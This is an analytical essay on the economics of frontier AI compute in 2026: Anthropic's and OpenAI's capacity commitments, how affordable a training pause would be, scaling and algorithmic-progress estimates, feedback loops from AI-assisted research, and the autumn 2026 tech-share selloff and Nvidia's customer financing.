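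Anthropic filled part of the gap by renting all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 in Memphis, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. This let it relax some usage limits. The original price was $1.25 billion a month. After further contracts up to October, the price will rise to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. Capacity at short notice is expensive. In *Anthropic, Amended*, a newsletter's reading of the revised prospectus, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates that Anthropic spent 58 cents on computing power for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter, up from 48 cents in the second. The sales that Anthropic lost to usage limits don't appear in its accounts, so the full cost of ordering too little capacity is unknown.

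Economists' standard rule for this kind of choice is the newsvendor rule, named after a seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. If a unit of capacity costs *c* and earns *p*, each unit short loses the seller *p* − *c*, and each unsold unit loses *c*. Average profit is highest when the chance of meeting all demand equals (*p* − *c*)/*p*, which is the profit margin. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic kept 12 per cent of its revenue after the cost of serving customers, so under the rule it should have accepted an 88 per cent chance of running short. A year later it kept 85 per cent, which lowered the acceptable chance to 15 per cent. Anthropic therefore had a reason to order much more capacity even if its demand forecast hadn't changed. However, the rule assumes that unsold stock costs the seller only once, whereas an unwanted data centre costs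 its tenant money for years.

That could happen if customers are slower to adopt AI than developers expect. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) says many large businesses still use AI for basic tasks that older models handle well, and have little of the infrastructure they would need for more consequential work. This comes from one columnist's experience with clients, so it is weak evidence about the whole market. But it identifies a delay that developers can't shorten by ordering more chips, because customers have to change how they work before they can use AI for more consequential work.

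### How overlapping orders amplify swings

Suppose a developer uses 100 units of computing power and expects to need 200 next year, so it orders 100 more. The following year it expects growth of 50 per cent, to 300 units, and again orders 100. The year after that it expects growth of 25 per cent, to 375, and orders 75. The developer's use of computing power grows every year, but the chip maker's sales are flat in the second year and fall by a quarter in the third. The companies that sell machinery to the chip maker could lose nearly all their orders, because a chip maker with falling sales doesn't need more machines.

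Delays make this worse when buyers order again before their earlier orders arrive. A careful developer would subtract what it already has on order from its next order, but it can't be sure which orders will arrive on time, so it has a reason to order some spare capacity. Rival developers may also order chips to serve the same customers. If OpenAI and Anthropic each expect to win a contract with the same bank, both order chips to serve it, and at least one will have to find another use for its chips.

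The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes how Anthropic rushed to buy computing capacity after demand for its coding and office tools took it by surprise. Its minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose nearly fivefold, from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion in June. Quarterly revenue rose almost sixfold over about the same period, so the orders had not outpaced sales. Revenue growth then slowed in the third quarter, and Anthropic has signed about $245 billion of further minimum commitments since June, a figure that includes leases. This pattern would fit either a reaction to past shortages or a correct expectation of high demand in 2028.

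Anthropic's planned capacity grows much more slowly after 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives the company's figures as 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, 5 in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028. Capacity would thus grow 3.6-fold in 2026, 1.9-fold in 2027 and about 1.6-fold in 2028. Even if everything goes to plan, suppliers that expanded to meet the growth of 2026 will see growth slow.

One unnamed customer accounted for $5.03 billion of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, or 34.5 per cent, and Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic. Anthropic says it intends to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as its own data centres open, and Cape Fear Advisors expects the SpaceX contracts to end first. SpaceX could then lose about a third of its revenue while Anthropic's total use of computing power was still rising.

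### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's revised prospectus of 2 November 2026 lists $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases as of 30 September, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. The disclosed total was $900.9 billion by the listing on 19 November, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months of 30 September, according to Asianet Newsable. The total excludes $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic may also pay under arrangements with no fixed price, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*.

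Earlier press totals for Anthropic's computing spending, $518 billion and $807 billion, covered different sets of contracts, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains. The lower figure came from a confidential draft and covered six partners. The higher one was MarketWatch's estimate of potential spending, whether or not it was firmly committed. Payments run until 2045, so dividing the total by a single year's revenue is a poor way to judge whether Anthropic can pay.

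OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so outsiders know much less about its obligations. Its best-known plan is Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure project whose costs it expects to share with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. OpenAI's share of the cost and its payment terms are not public. OpenAI's capacity in 2025 was somewhat larger than Anthropic's.

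Anthropic's largest named contracts, as Tom's Hardware lists them, differ greatly in how easily the company can leave:

| Supplier | Amount | Term | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161bn | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5bn | To July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
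| Amazon | At least $110bn | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | To May 2033 | After a serious breach, or for parts not delivered |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6bn | Into 2033 | After a serious breach, or missed delivery or availability targets |
| Lambda | About $41.3bn | Into 2034 | Either side can end $34.9bn if Lambda fails to lease its site in time |
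| AMD | Over $20bn expected | First capacity in 2027 | Only if AMD seriously breaches the contract |

Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon the minimums in their contracts even if it doesn't use the capacity. Across all its contracts, about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, or 24 per cent, is conditional or can be terminated. Anthropic couldn't cancel all of that just because it wanted fewer chips, since many of the conditions concern the supplier, such as whether it can get financing, a site or regulatory approval.

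Anthropic has more freedom to delay some orders it hasn't yet made. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, the company secures buildings and power early but puts off committing to chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain". This means it doesn't have to forecast its chip needs as far ahead, and the chips it eventually buys will be newer.

Reselling unwanted capacity is easier with some chips than others. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that Google's TPUs are riskier to lease to someone else than Nvidia's chips, because fewer customers can use them. Anthropic's TPU contracts are also among the hardest to cancel. Most of the company's flexibility is in Nvidia chips, especially those it rents from SpaceX.

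### Do fixed payments make a pause harder?

Deciding not to train a model saves the full cost of the computing power if the developer hasn't yet signed for capacity, but very little afterwards. Anthropic's $70.7 billion for the year is about $5.9 billion a month. If the company divides its capacity as it did in early 2026, about $3.9 billion of that will pay for training, research and internal use, and Anthropic would owe this whether or not it paused.

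But a pause wouldn't make the bill any larger, and a cluster earns nothing while it is training a model anyway. During a pause, Anthropic could use the cluster to serve customers. The company runs all its computing power as one shared pool and has software that spreads work across different makers' chips. In the first half of 2026, each dollar it spent on serving customers brought in about $6.80 of revenue, so reassigned chips would cover their cost even at a seventh of that rate (before partner fees and marketing). But moving all the training and research capacity would more than triple the capacity for customers. Unmet demand is probably not that large, so some chips would stand idle or serve customers at lower prices. Even so, a pause of a few months could leave Anthropic with more cash than it would otherwise have had.

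A longer pause could cut the revenue that pays for the contracts. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A pause wouldn't remove all of that revenue, since many customers would have kept using the old model if there had been no new one. But openly downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, so a company that paused alone for half a year might have to compete with nearly free versions of what it sells. Anthropic's customers pay by use and can leave quickly, while most of its infrastructure costs are fixed. Anthropic lists this mismatch as a risk, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

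If a year-long pause halved Anthropic's revenue from the October run rate, to about $40 billion, revenue would fall $30 billion short of the year's commitments, before salaries and other costs. Anthropic could still afford the pause, because it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and bank credit at the end of September and raised about $105 billion more, before fees, from the listing and private placement.

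The same pause in 2028 would be harder to afford. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five contracts with the largest stated amounts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered the capacity. Missing revenue targets would also raise the interest rate on notes that Anthropic can issue to Broadcom from 9 to 13 per cent. Fixed payments are therefore a small obstacle to a short pause in 2027 but a much larger one to a long pause later, when the bills are larger and the cash may be gone.

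Both cases assume that rivals keep training. If every developer paused, including those whose models anyone can download, customers would have no newer model to move to, and revenue would hold up better. According to thezvi, Anthropic's prospectus rules out unilateral pacing and makes most pacing conditional on the rest of the industry. That position is consistent with pressure from fixed payments, but a company with no long contracts would take the same position if it feared losing customers.

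A pause at one company might also free chips for another. SpaceX's prospectus describes its computing power as available both for its own models and for outside customers, and Anthropic, whose models compete directly with SpaceX's Grok, now rents a large part of it. If Anthropic gave notice in January 2027, it could leave the first of its two SpaceX contracts by early April. SpaceX could then train Grok on the same chips or rent them to another developer, so the industry's total training might not fall.

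Data centres that Anthropic has already ordered would continue to open during a pause. If its capacity grows steadily from 5 to 9.5 gigawatts over 2027, and it stops training for the first six months, it would restart with about 45% more capacity than it had in January. It could use the extra chips to make up part of the lost time.

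## How much capability the money buys

Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of computing power, so each equal gain requires multiplying computing power by the same factor and costs more than the one before. The 45 per cent of extra capacity that Anthropic might have after a six-month pause would be worth about two points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a gain that frontier models now make in roughly two months.

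### What ten times the computing power buys

A language model learns by guessing the next piece of a text over and over, and its *loss* measures how bad the guesses are. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a standard formula for how loss falls as training grows:

loss = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

*C* is the number of calculations in the training run, and 1.7 is the loss that would remain however large *C* became. Each tenfold increase in *C* removes 30 per cent of the remaining loss above 1.7 and costs ten times as much as the one before. Halving the loss above 1.7 takes about 87 times as many calculations.

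Gundlach and colleagues conclude that cheap models will catch up. They compare a developer whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year with someone who spends $1,000 on a new model every year. Cheaper chips and better algorithms help both. The big spender's lead widens for about three years and then shrinks, because less and less room for improvement remains. If they are right, investors are paying for a lead that won't last. But their formula describes how well a model imitates a fixed body of text, so the conclusion may not hold for models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves. Among real models, the gap between the best and those in a fixed price range narrowed on one benchmark, but the data on training budgets were inconclusive.

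Returns look steadier on the ECI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) estimates from Epoch AI's data that a model gains about 6.5 points each time its training compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), or 15 points for every tenfold increase. Going from 135 to 150 therefore takes the same tenfold increase as going from 150 to 165. If 15 points also bring in ten times the revenue, as the AI Futures Project's curve suggests, the added revenue could cover the larger compute bill each time. However, models trained with more compute also tend to be newer and have better algorithms, so some of the estimated gain may come from algorithms rather than compute.

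### The same chips do more each year

Better algorithms reach the same capability with less computing power. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that needed 9,000 chips two years ago needs 1,000 today.

Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The estimates differ partly because they cover different stages of training. The usual figure for pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, is threefold, while two estimates for all stages together are 3.5-fold and tenfold. Recent progress is also hard to measure because developers have published little about the computing power behind their models since 2024.

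Measured growth in computing power also depends on what one counts. Epoch AI tracks chip sales in *Data Insights* and developers' spending in *The finances of AI*.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of training runs, since 2010 | 4 to 5 times | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Total AI chips | 3.3 times | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | Epoch AI |
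| Anthropic's spending on computing power | 4 times | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's spending on computing power | 3 times | Epoch AI |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.4 times | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.5 to 10 times | Cunningham and colleagues |

Training compute has grown faster than the supply of chips partly because training runs last longer. Epoch AI found that training time had grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and expects runs to reach a limit of about nine months around 2027. Beyond that length, a developer would do better to start later with newer chips and algorithms. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth in training compute would drop to about 3.6-fold unless developers made up the difference with more chips.

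By these figures, capability would keep rising even if a safety signal made investors freeze every developer's budget. A year later, the same money would buy 1.4 times as much computing power, and threefold algorithmic progress would make that equivalent to 4.2 times the original amount. Capability would rise by about 8 points instead of 15. The slowdown could be larger if better algorithms depend on bigger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pretraining algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold for small models.

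### Most research computing power never reaches a released model

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that only 9.6 per cent went on the final training runs of models the company released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. The share was 12.3 per cent at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at its rival MiniMax. Because experiments often leave chips idle, final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending.

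Some of the money also goes to serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing power for research and training and $2.7 billion on serving customers. It also reports that OpenAI's commitments for 2026 came to about $50 billion for all purposes, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

If OpenAI still divides its research spending as it did in 2024, postponing a final training run would affect only about a tenth of that spending. The company could move that tenth to experiments, find better algorithms and train a stronger model when it resumed. A pause that covered only final runs would therefore slow capability gains less than its length suggests.

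The same split helps rivals catch up, because a company that learns which ideas worked can skip many of the failed experiments and spend a larger share of its money on the final run. MiniMax's higher share fits this explanation, but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it.

### AI systems as researchers

If AI systems do part of the research, each dollar can buy more algorithmic progress, and the next model may arrive sooner. Anthropic measures AI's part in its own research with an index that uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI. At the second-highest level, where AI "leads", Claude completes most of a task from a short instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* It led or collaborated closely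 with people on more than 90 per cent of the work. It did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas Anthropic measured.

The company's own model produced these ratings. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, had Claude investigate how staff carried them out, and had a separate Claude evaluator assign the levels. An outside check would be useful, because when METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about research automation, it found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey, and METR criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions.

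Even if the 26 per cent figure is accurate, it doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If the tasks Claude leads made up 26 per cent of working hours and Claude did them instantly, research would go 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74 per cent would still take as long as before. METR later estimated that Anthropic's in-house capability index had been growing 1.9 times as fast as before. This is higher than 1.35, perhaps because Claude also speeds up the tasks it doesn't lead. The estimate's margin of error includes a doubling, so it is unclear whether the pace has doubled.

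At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of AI agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August, according to a company chart that Willison (2026) describes. Use increased steeply in late July, and Willison guesses that staff had just gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If so, a new model began to affect research weeks before customers could pay for it. The capital loop takes far longer, since new data centres alone can take a year or two to build. The chart measures only how much researchers use agents, and they may use them heavily for work that contributes little.

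Human review can also hold the research back. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic couldn't review code as fast as Claude wrote it. The computing power needed for experiments could become the next constraint. An agent may design ten experiments in the time a person takes to design one, but running all ten still takes ten times the computing power. Economists have tried to estimate how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but they haven't reached a clear result.

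Agents may also run out of easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest, and discusses the common view that agents so far pick only the low-hanging fruit. Some improvements are also limited in size. For example, if a program already runs a chip at half its capacity, no agent can more than double the program's speed.

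### Fifteen per cent per point

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI research could keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. More capable AI adds to research effort, more effort improves algorithms, and better algorithms make AI more capable. Each link has an *elasticity*, the percentage change in the effect for a 1 per cent change in the cause, and the loop's strength is the product of the three elasticities. If the product is above one, growth speeds up by itself, but if it is below one, growth fades unless people keep adding researchers or chips.

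They put the link from effort to algorithms at 1, because both had been growing about threefold a year (ln 3 / ln 3 = 1). This figure already allows for ideas getting harder to find. The link from algorithms to capability is 6.5 ECI points per factor of *e*, on the assumption that better algorithms help as much as more computing power. Almost nobody has measured the remaining link, the extra research effort *r* from one more ECI point, so they calculate how large it would have to be:

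1 × *r* × 6.5 > 1, so *r* > 0.15

To pass the threshold, each additional point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass it if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research at least 15 per cent more productive.

Each point of capability raises engineers' productivity by an estimated 9 per cent or so. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on their productivity. In a later survey for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain. Spread over the 16 points between 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, that gain is ln 4 / 16, or 0.087 per point, which gives a loop strength of about 0.6. For the loop to reach the threshold over the same 16 points, AI would have had to make research about ten times as productive.

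The result depends heavily on the threefold figure for algorithms. If research effort had tripled while algorithms improved tenfold, the first link would be ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the estimate of 9. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be at most about 4 per cent per point over 16 points. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's economists call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also expect the effect of each point to grow as models improve.

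Faster research wouldn't necessarily bring in more money. AI might become much better at optimising algorithms, where a program can check the answer, without getting much better at the work most customers pay for. The research loop would then speed up while the revenue that pays for chips lagged behind.

### A worked example of the capital loop's gain

This example uses round numbers to show how to calculate the gain of the capital loop, not to estimate the real gain. Suppose frontier models gain 15 ECI points a year and every 15 points multiply revenue by ten. Suppose also that the computing power used in training grows fivefold a year, algorithms improve threefold or sixfold, and developers spend a fixed share of revenue on computing power.

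With threefold algorithmic progress, effective computing power grows 5 × 3 = 15-fold a year. Natural logarithms turn these multiples into quantities that one can divide:

points per unit of log computing power = 15 / ln 15 = 15 / 2.71 = 5.5

log revenue per point = ln 10 / 15 = 2.30 / 15 = 0.154

loop gain = 5.5 × 0.154 = 0.85

With sixfold progress, effective computing power grows 30-fold, and the gain is ln 10 / ln 30 = 2.30 / 3.40 = 0.68. Algorithms then account for more of the 15 points and the money for less.

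With a gain of 0.85, if an investor pays for 1 per cent more computing power, the first trip round the loop adds 0.85 per cent, the second 0.72 per cent, and so on. The total increase, including the original 1 per cent, approaches 1 / (1 − 0.85), or about 6.7 per cent. With a gain of 0.68, it approaches about 3.1 per cent. In both cases the additions shrink, so the growth doesn't sustain itself. The loop amplifies cuts by the same factor, so a safety signal that reduced investment a little could eventually reduce training by several times as much. This would take a long time, because if each trip takes two years and the gain is 0.85, a 1 per cent cut would grow to only 2.6 per cent after four years.

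Two of the inputs are correlations: the revenue that each ECI point brings in, and the ECI points that computing power buys. Computing power and algorithms improved together, so dividing the 15 points between them is partly guesswork. Other plausible growth rates change the answer:

| Growth in computing power | Algorithms 3x a year | Algorithms 6x a year | Algorithms 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
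| 5 times a year | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| 3.3 times a year | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.66 |

If computing power grew more slowly, the gain is higher because the same 15 points came from fewer chips. Cunningham and colleagues use a slope of 15 points for each tenfold increase, which also gives a gain of almost exactly 1.

The assumption that spending grows in proportion to revenue fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. OpenAI's revenue run rate grew about 3.4-fold a year from the end of 2024 to September 2026, close to the threefold growth in its spending on computing power. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year, while its spending grew fourfold. If spending always responded to revenue as weakly as Anthropic's did, the gain in the example would fall from 0.85 to about 0.5.

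The gain could rise above one if investors paid for computing power well ahead of revenue, or if each point brought in more revenue than before. AI's contribution to AI research could also raise it above one. Cunningham and colleagues' model adds the strength of the research loop to that of the capital loop. With the example's slope of 5.5 points and the 9 per cent estimate, the research loop contributes about 0.5, for a total of about 1.3. With Anthropic's weaker spending response, the total is about 1.0. If AI has only doubled research productivity, it is about 0.75. These totals would be higher under the model's full condition, which also counts revenue spent on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues leave a proper estimate with both loops to future work.

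A total above one might go unnoticed for years. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models AI research with a delay between an improvement and the better research it leads to. The length of the delay limits how fast improvements amplify themselves but doesn't affect whether they do. At a strength of 1.3, a push would grow by at most 14 per cent a year if each trip around the loop took two years, and by up to 69 per cent if it took six months. Growth of 14 per cent would be very hard to detect in an industry whose training runs already grow four- or fivefold a year. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that extreme accelerations may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and that nearly all the evidence on automated research comes from what companies choose to publish.

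Burtsev also finds that shared improvements can put an industry above the threshold even when no single company is above it. Suppose two developers each have a research loop with a strength of 0.7, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements, through published papers or staff who change jobs. Together they reach 1.1. If one stopped its research completely, the other would fall back to 0.7, so in this case a pause at one company would also slow its rival.

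## What slows investment for reasons other than safety

The capital loop can slow even if no AI system does any harm. More spending on AI raises the revenue investors need to see, puts more computing capacity on the market, uses up power and memory chips, adds to debt, and fills investors' portfolios with AI shares. Each of these effects makes further investment harder and so forms a balancing loop inside the capital loop.

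### Limits that come with growth

As companies spend more on data centres, investors want more evidence of revenue. If they don't get it, they pay less for the companies' shares, which makes the next data centre more expensive to finance. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were on track to spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026, according to National Herald's *Nasdaq slides as tech earnings deepen doubts over AI spending returns*. In October, Meta reported its first cash outflow in more than a decade, and its shares fell even though its results beat analysts' forecasts, according to The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq end sharply lower as revived AI doubts ignite tech selloff*. Doubts about returns can grow for a year or two while data centres are being built, but they often affect share prices within a day of quarterly results.

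Price competition has a similar delay. If many companies order data centres in the same year, the capacity comes onto the market together a year or two later, rents fall, and building another data centre looks less profitable. The evidence that this has started is weak. In October, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told the heads of *neoclouds*, companies that buy Nvidia's chips and rent out the computing power, that they charged too little and that Elon Musk got better rates for the same chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's Days as an Open Checkbook for the AI Economy Are Numbered*. Huang had an interest in higher rents, because they would help his customers pay for chips. Nvidia kept 74.8 per cent of its revenue after production costs in the quarter to 25 October and expected to keep 71 to 72 per cent in the next. The expected fall may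 reflect rivals pushing down chip prices, but more expensive memory would also lower the margin.

Because of hardware shortages, extra money may not buy extra training for some time. *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) reports that production of Nvidia's chips and systems could fall about $100 billion short of demand in 2027. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters, and the latest increase came mainly from multiyear contracts for memory (*Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, Tom's Hardware, 2026). About half of the $390 billion falls due in the financial year ending in January 2028, so the shortages can take more than a year to ease.

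The shortage may be less severe than Nvidia has publicly suggested. In August, Huang told investors that Nvidia needed much more supply. Hindustan Times reported that he told his finance team the same month that the company faced a glut of chip wafers and memory it had promised to buy. Both could be true if different parts run short at different times, or if Nvidia had ordered too far ahead.

Data centres also need land, permits and a grid connection, and local opposition can hold up all three. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated in November 2026 that possible construction pauses put at risk about 30 per cent of the US capacity expected in 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). The estimate reflects the risk of political delays more than the shortage of power. Either problem would affect training about two years later.

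Debt lets companies build before they have the revenue, but they owe interest whether or not the revenue arrives. As their debts grow, lenders charge higher rates, and fewer new projects are worth building. The neocloud CoreWeave has borrowed about $35 billion. On 5 November, insuring its debt against default for five years cost a record 12.7 per cent of the insured amount per year. If lenders would recover 40 per cent of their money after a default, a common assumption, this price implies a default risk of about 21 per cent a year, although part of the price is the insurer's reward for taking the risk. Higher rates affect new loans immediately, but affect old fixed-rate loans only when the borrower has to replace them.

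Investors also limit how much they hold of any one company or industry, so a rise in AI share prices can lead them to sell. Suppose a fund has reached its limit of 10 per cent in AI shares. If those shares double in price and the rest of its holdings don't change, they make up 18 per cent of the fund, and it has to sell 45 per cent of them to get back to 10. The limit takes effect when the fund next adjusts its holdings of listed shares, or when a private company next tries to raise money. It is hard to measure how much more AI investment these limits allow, but developers wanted large sums. OpenAI was seeking up to $20 billion in the same month that Anthropic's listing and private placement raised more than $100 billion.

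### The autumn of 2026

Chip shares started to fall well before other technology shares. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks large chip companies, reached its record high on 22 June and had fallen by about a quarter by 22 October. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of the shares on the Nasdaq exchange, kept rising until 6 October.

On 22 October, the Nasdaq fell 2.6 per cent after several companies, including Meta, published results. Oil prices also rose that day after attacks on Saudi targets, and investors worried that inflation would force the US central bank to keep raising interest rates. A week later, Alphabet's shares had their largest one-day percentage fall on record because of concerns about its search advertising, cash outflows and spending plans. On 30 October, Intel's shares fell 28.6 per cent after a disappointing forecast, and the Nasdaq fell another 2.9 per cent,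 leaving it 7.8 per cent below its record.

The largest fall came on 5 November, two days after the Democrats won control of Congress and several governorships in the midterm elections. The Nasdaq lost 5.5 per cent, its worst day since April 2025, and ended nearly 12 per cent below its record. Nvidia fell 9 per cent and the semiconductor index 12 per cent. The day before, the wider market had risen and the Nasdaq had gained 1.4 per cent, according to Financial Express' *$1 trillion tech wipeout*, but data-centre shares had already fallen.

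Investors feared that election winners would delay data centres. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, had promised to ban data-centre approvals until the state passed protections, according to Business Today's *Wall Street bleeds*. Texas has 27 per cent of planned US data-centre capacity. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wanted the House to make pausing AI development a priority from its first day.

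Frontier developers were trying to raise money during the same weeks. EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) dates the news of OpenAI's lower target to 30 October. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports the first payment to OpenAI, and Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* reports the later total. UNN's *AI giant OpenAI valued at $1.25 trillion* (2026) reports the lower prices that investors were discussing for Anthropic. Exame (2026) reports the position on 1 December.

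| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's funding round | Anthropic's valuation |
|---|---|---|
| September and October | $30bn or more sought at $1.4tn | $2tn sought |
| 30 October | About $20bn sought at $1.25tn | |
| 6 November | $11bn received | $1.2tn to $1.3tn under discussion |
| 12 November | $15bn received | |
| 19 November | | $1.5tn at listing |
| 1 December | Up to $20bn sought, round still open | About $1.4tn in trading |

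The Financial Times reported OpenAI's reduced target six days before the fall of 5 November, so that fall can't explain the reduction, though the decline in October might. OpenAI had problems of its own. It made an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter, about 24 times Anthropic's, and some investors thought the two companies' valuations should be further apart. Some of its backers disliked how it had handled the round, critics questioned its annualised revenue figures, and advisers reported an unprecedented lack of interest among wealthy private clients, according to TechCentral.ie. The company had also postponed its stock market listing to the first half of 2027, so investors would have to wait longer before they could easily sell.

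The smaller round leaves OpenAI less time before it needs more money. Its operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, excluding staff pay in shares. At that rate, $20 billion would last about five and a half months and $30 billion about eight, although accounting losses differ from the cash a company uses. Judging by its valuation, investors were still paying 47 per cent more for OpenAI's shares than in March.

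The industry as a whole did not run short of money either. Anthropic's share sales and the $15 billion for OpenAI came to about $122 billion, as much as OpenAI had raised in its record round in March. Chip sales were also still growing. Nvidia reported record revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October and expected about $130 billion in the next. Lower share prices had made it more expensive for some companies to raise money, but had not yet reduced the supply of chips for training.

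### What Nvidia said about its customers

Nvidia's stricter terms for financing its customers don't appear to be why its chief executive, Huang, left around the same time. Nvidia announced his resignation on 12 November without giving a reason. Five days later, it said he had resigned after the disclosure of personal behaviour inconsistent with its code of conduct, and that the board did not intend to reinstate him, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). Huang was still in charge when the company paused some financing deals in August, and in October he told the neoclouds that they would need upfront payments from their own customers to get chips.

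Colette Kress, the Nvidia finance chief who became interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that the company's commitments to neoclouds take effect only if the neocloud finds its own financing and gets the computing capacity running. If a customer misses its construction deadlines, she said, "Our guarantee doesn't exist anymore." Observer's *Nvidia's Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026) reports that she described this as a clarification of existing contracts. She said Nvidia would look hard at which customers it helped, but didn't say that its customers in general were unable to pay. UBS estimated that a retreat by Nvidia could take $50 billion or more out of the market.

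### When a chip maker pays its own customers

Suppose a developer gets $6 billion a year from customers and outside investors and spends it all on one company's chips. The chip maker invests half of its sales revenue in the developer, which spends 80 per cent of that investment on more chips. The first $6 billion of sales therefore leads to a $3 billion investment and another $2.4 billion of sales, and so on. Each trip round this loop returns 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the previous sales, so the total is:

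sales = $6 billion / (1 − 0.4) = $10 billion

Supplier financing has raised the chip maker's sales by two-thirds. The chip maker has invested $5 billion in the developer and owns a larger share of it. The developer can train on far more chips than it could have bought with outside money alone. If other investors take the $10 billion of sales as a sign of demand, they may invest more too.

If the outside money halves to $3 billion and the chip maker keeps investing half of its sales revenue, sales fall to $5 billion. But its stake in the developer has probably lost value too, which gives it a reason to be more careful. If it cuts its investment to a quarter of revenue, only 20 per cent of each round of sales comes back as further sales, and sales fall to $3.75 billion. The 50 per cent fall in outside funding has then reduced chip sales by 62.5 per cent.

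Nvidia has invested nearly $50 billion in frontier developers, according to Fortune (2026). It has also promised that until April 2032 it will buy computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell, and it guarantees some customers' leases and loans. The guarantees cost nothing at first, but Nvidia has to pay if the customer can't, which is most likely when demand for its chips is weak. As of the end of October, the most Nvidia could have had to pay under these guarantees was $118 billion, slightly more than its revenue for one quarter. Up to $105 billion of that backs a single campus leased to OpenAI.

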